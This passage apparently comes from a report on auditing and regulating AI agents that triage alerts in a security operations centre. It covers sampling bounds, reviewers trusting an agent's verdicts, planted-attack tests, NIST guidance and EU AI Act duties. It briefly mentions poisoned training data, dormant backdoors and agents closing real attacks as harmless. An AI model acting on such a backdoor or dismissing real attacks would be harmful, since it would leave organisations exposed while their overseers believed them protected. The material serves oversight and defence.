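The bound is even less informative when attacks are rare. In a SOC where 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack, a tool that closed every alert without examining it would pass the same audit 74% of the time. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check 30,000 closed alerts and find no missed attacks, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per alert.

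Reviewers also miss attacks. If they recognise a share *s* of the attacks in the sample, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's "harmless" verdict caught 54% of the planted attacks, while unaided analysts caught 83%. If alert reviewers performed the same way, a clean audit of 3,000 closures would be consistent with up to about 163 missed attacks among the 88,000 when reviewers see the verdicts, and up to about 106 when they don't. Hiding the verdict from reviewers therefore makes the audit more informative without adding staff.

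A SOC can also focus some reviews on closures that are likely to be wrong, such as those made after a search found nothing or those for alerts about administrators' accounts. This should find more missed attacks per hour of review, but the results don't apply to other closures, so the SOC still needs to review a random sample of those.

Planted attacks give a stronger result for the kinds of attack they cover. If the tool catches 60 out of 60, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such attacks below 5%. A queue of 88,000 alerts with an attack rate of 1 in 10,000 contains about nine attacks, so at that miss rate the tool would miss fewer than one on average. Real attacks may not resemble the planted ones, so the random audit is still useful despite its weak bound. Both results apply only to the version the SOC tested, and the SOC has to restart the count when the model changes.

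### Guidance from NIST

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary guidance for AI in every industry. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, the framework defines a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls. A SOC could use it to decide who is responsible for the agent and what to measure, but the SOC would have to set its own limit on missed attacks.

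NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics. Taddeo and colleagues, by contrast, want standards to aim at reliability instead of trust. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more specific to security, but it is unfinished. It applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST plans to publish an initial public draft after considering the comments. In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber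 SI Profile* page. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a presidential order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use NIST's draft profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A company that ignored the profile would then have to defend its choices after a breach.

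On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The update may include one part on attacks on AI systems and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would be relevant if an agent isolated the wrong server without having been hacked.

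### Binding duties in the European Union

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set binding requirements only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection where appropriate against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The Act's *Recital 76* identifies training data as one of the assets that attackers can exploit.

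Most SOC tools probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. That class includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but impose no duties.

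The Commission's example is less helpful for an agent that can act, because the tool it describes only raises alerts and operates separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent with permission to isolate a control server could interrupt the grid's operation, even though its purpose is still cybersecurity. The wording of recital 55 suggests that such an agent would remain outside the class, but the example doesn't confirm this.

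The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May 2026. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators.

A security tool can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. According to the European Commission, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and the product requires third-party assessment. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that classified AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk.

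The European Union has since narrowed its definition of a safety function to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers them, so some security components in devices may still be high-risk. This matters more to device makers than to a SOC that uses an agent to read office logins.

Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply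 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Organisations in the EU that provide or use AI systems, including ordinary SOCs, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Before the 2026 regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Training analysts to understand a tool's errors would be a sensible way to meet the current duty, but the analysts in Bono's study missed many of the planted attacks even though they knew the agent's accuracy.

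### What can a certificate show?

A certificate can show that an assessor checked a named version of a product against stated requirements on a given date. Certificates are most useful for things customers can't inspect themselves, such as how the supplier protects its training data and tests its updates. A certificate could also confirm that the supplier carried out the adversarial training that a standard requires.

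An assessment of a security tool can't rule out a dormant backdoor or cover attacks invented later, and it may not apply to the tool's next version. The assessor also can't know how many attacks the tool will miss in a particular company's queue, or whether the company's analysts will check the tool's verdicts.

The value of a certificate also depends on who did the assessment and what it covered. Under the AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. This rule applies only to cybersecurity, so a triage agent could satisfy it and still close real attacks as harmless.
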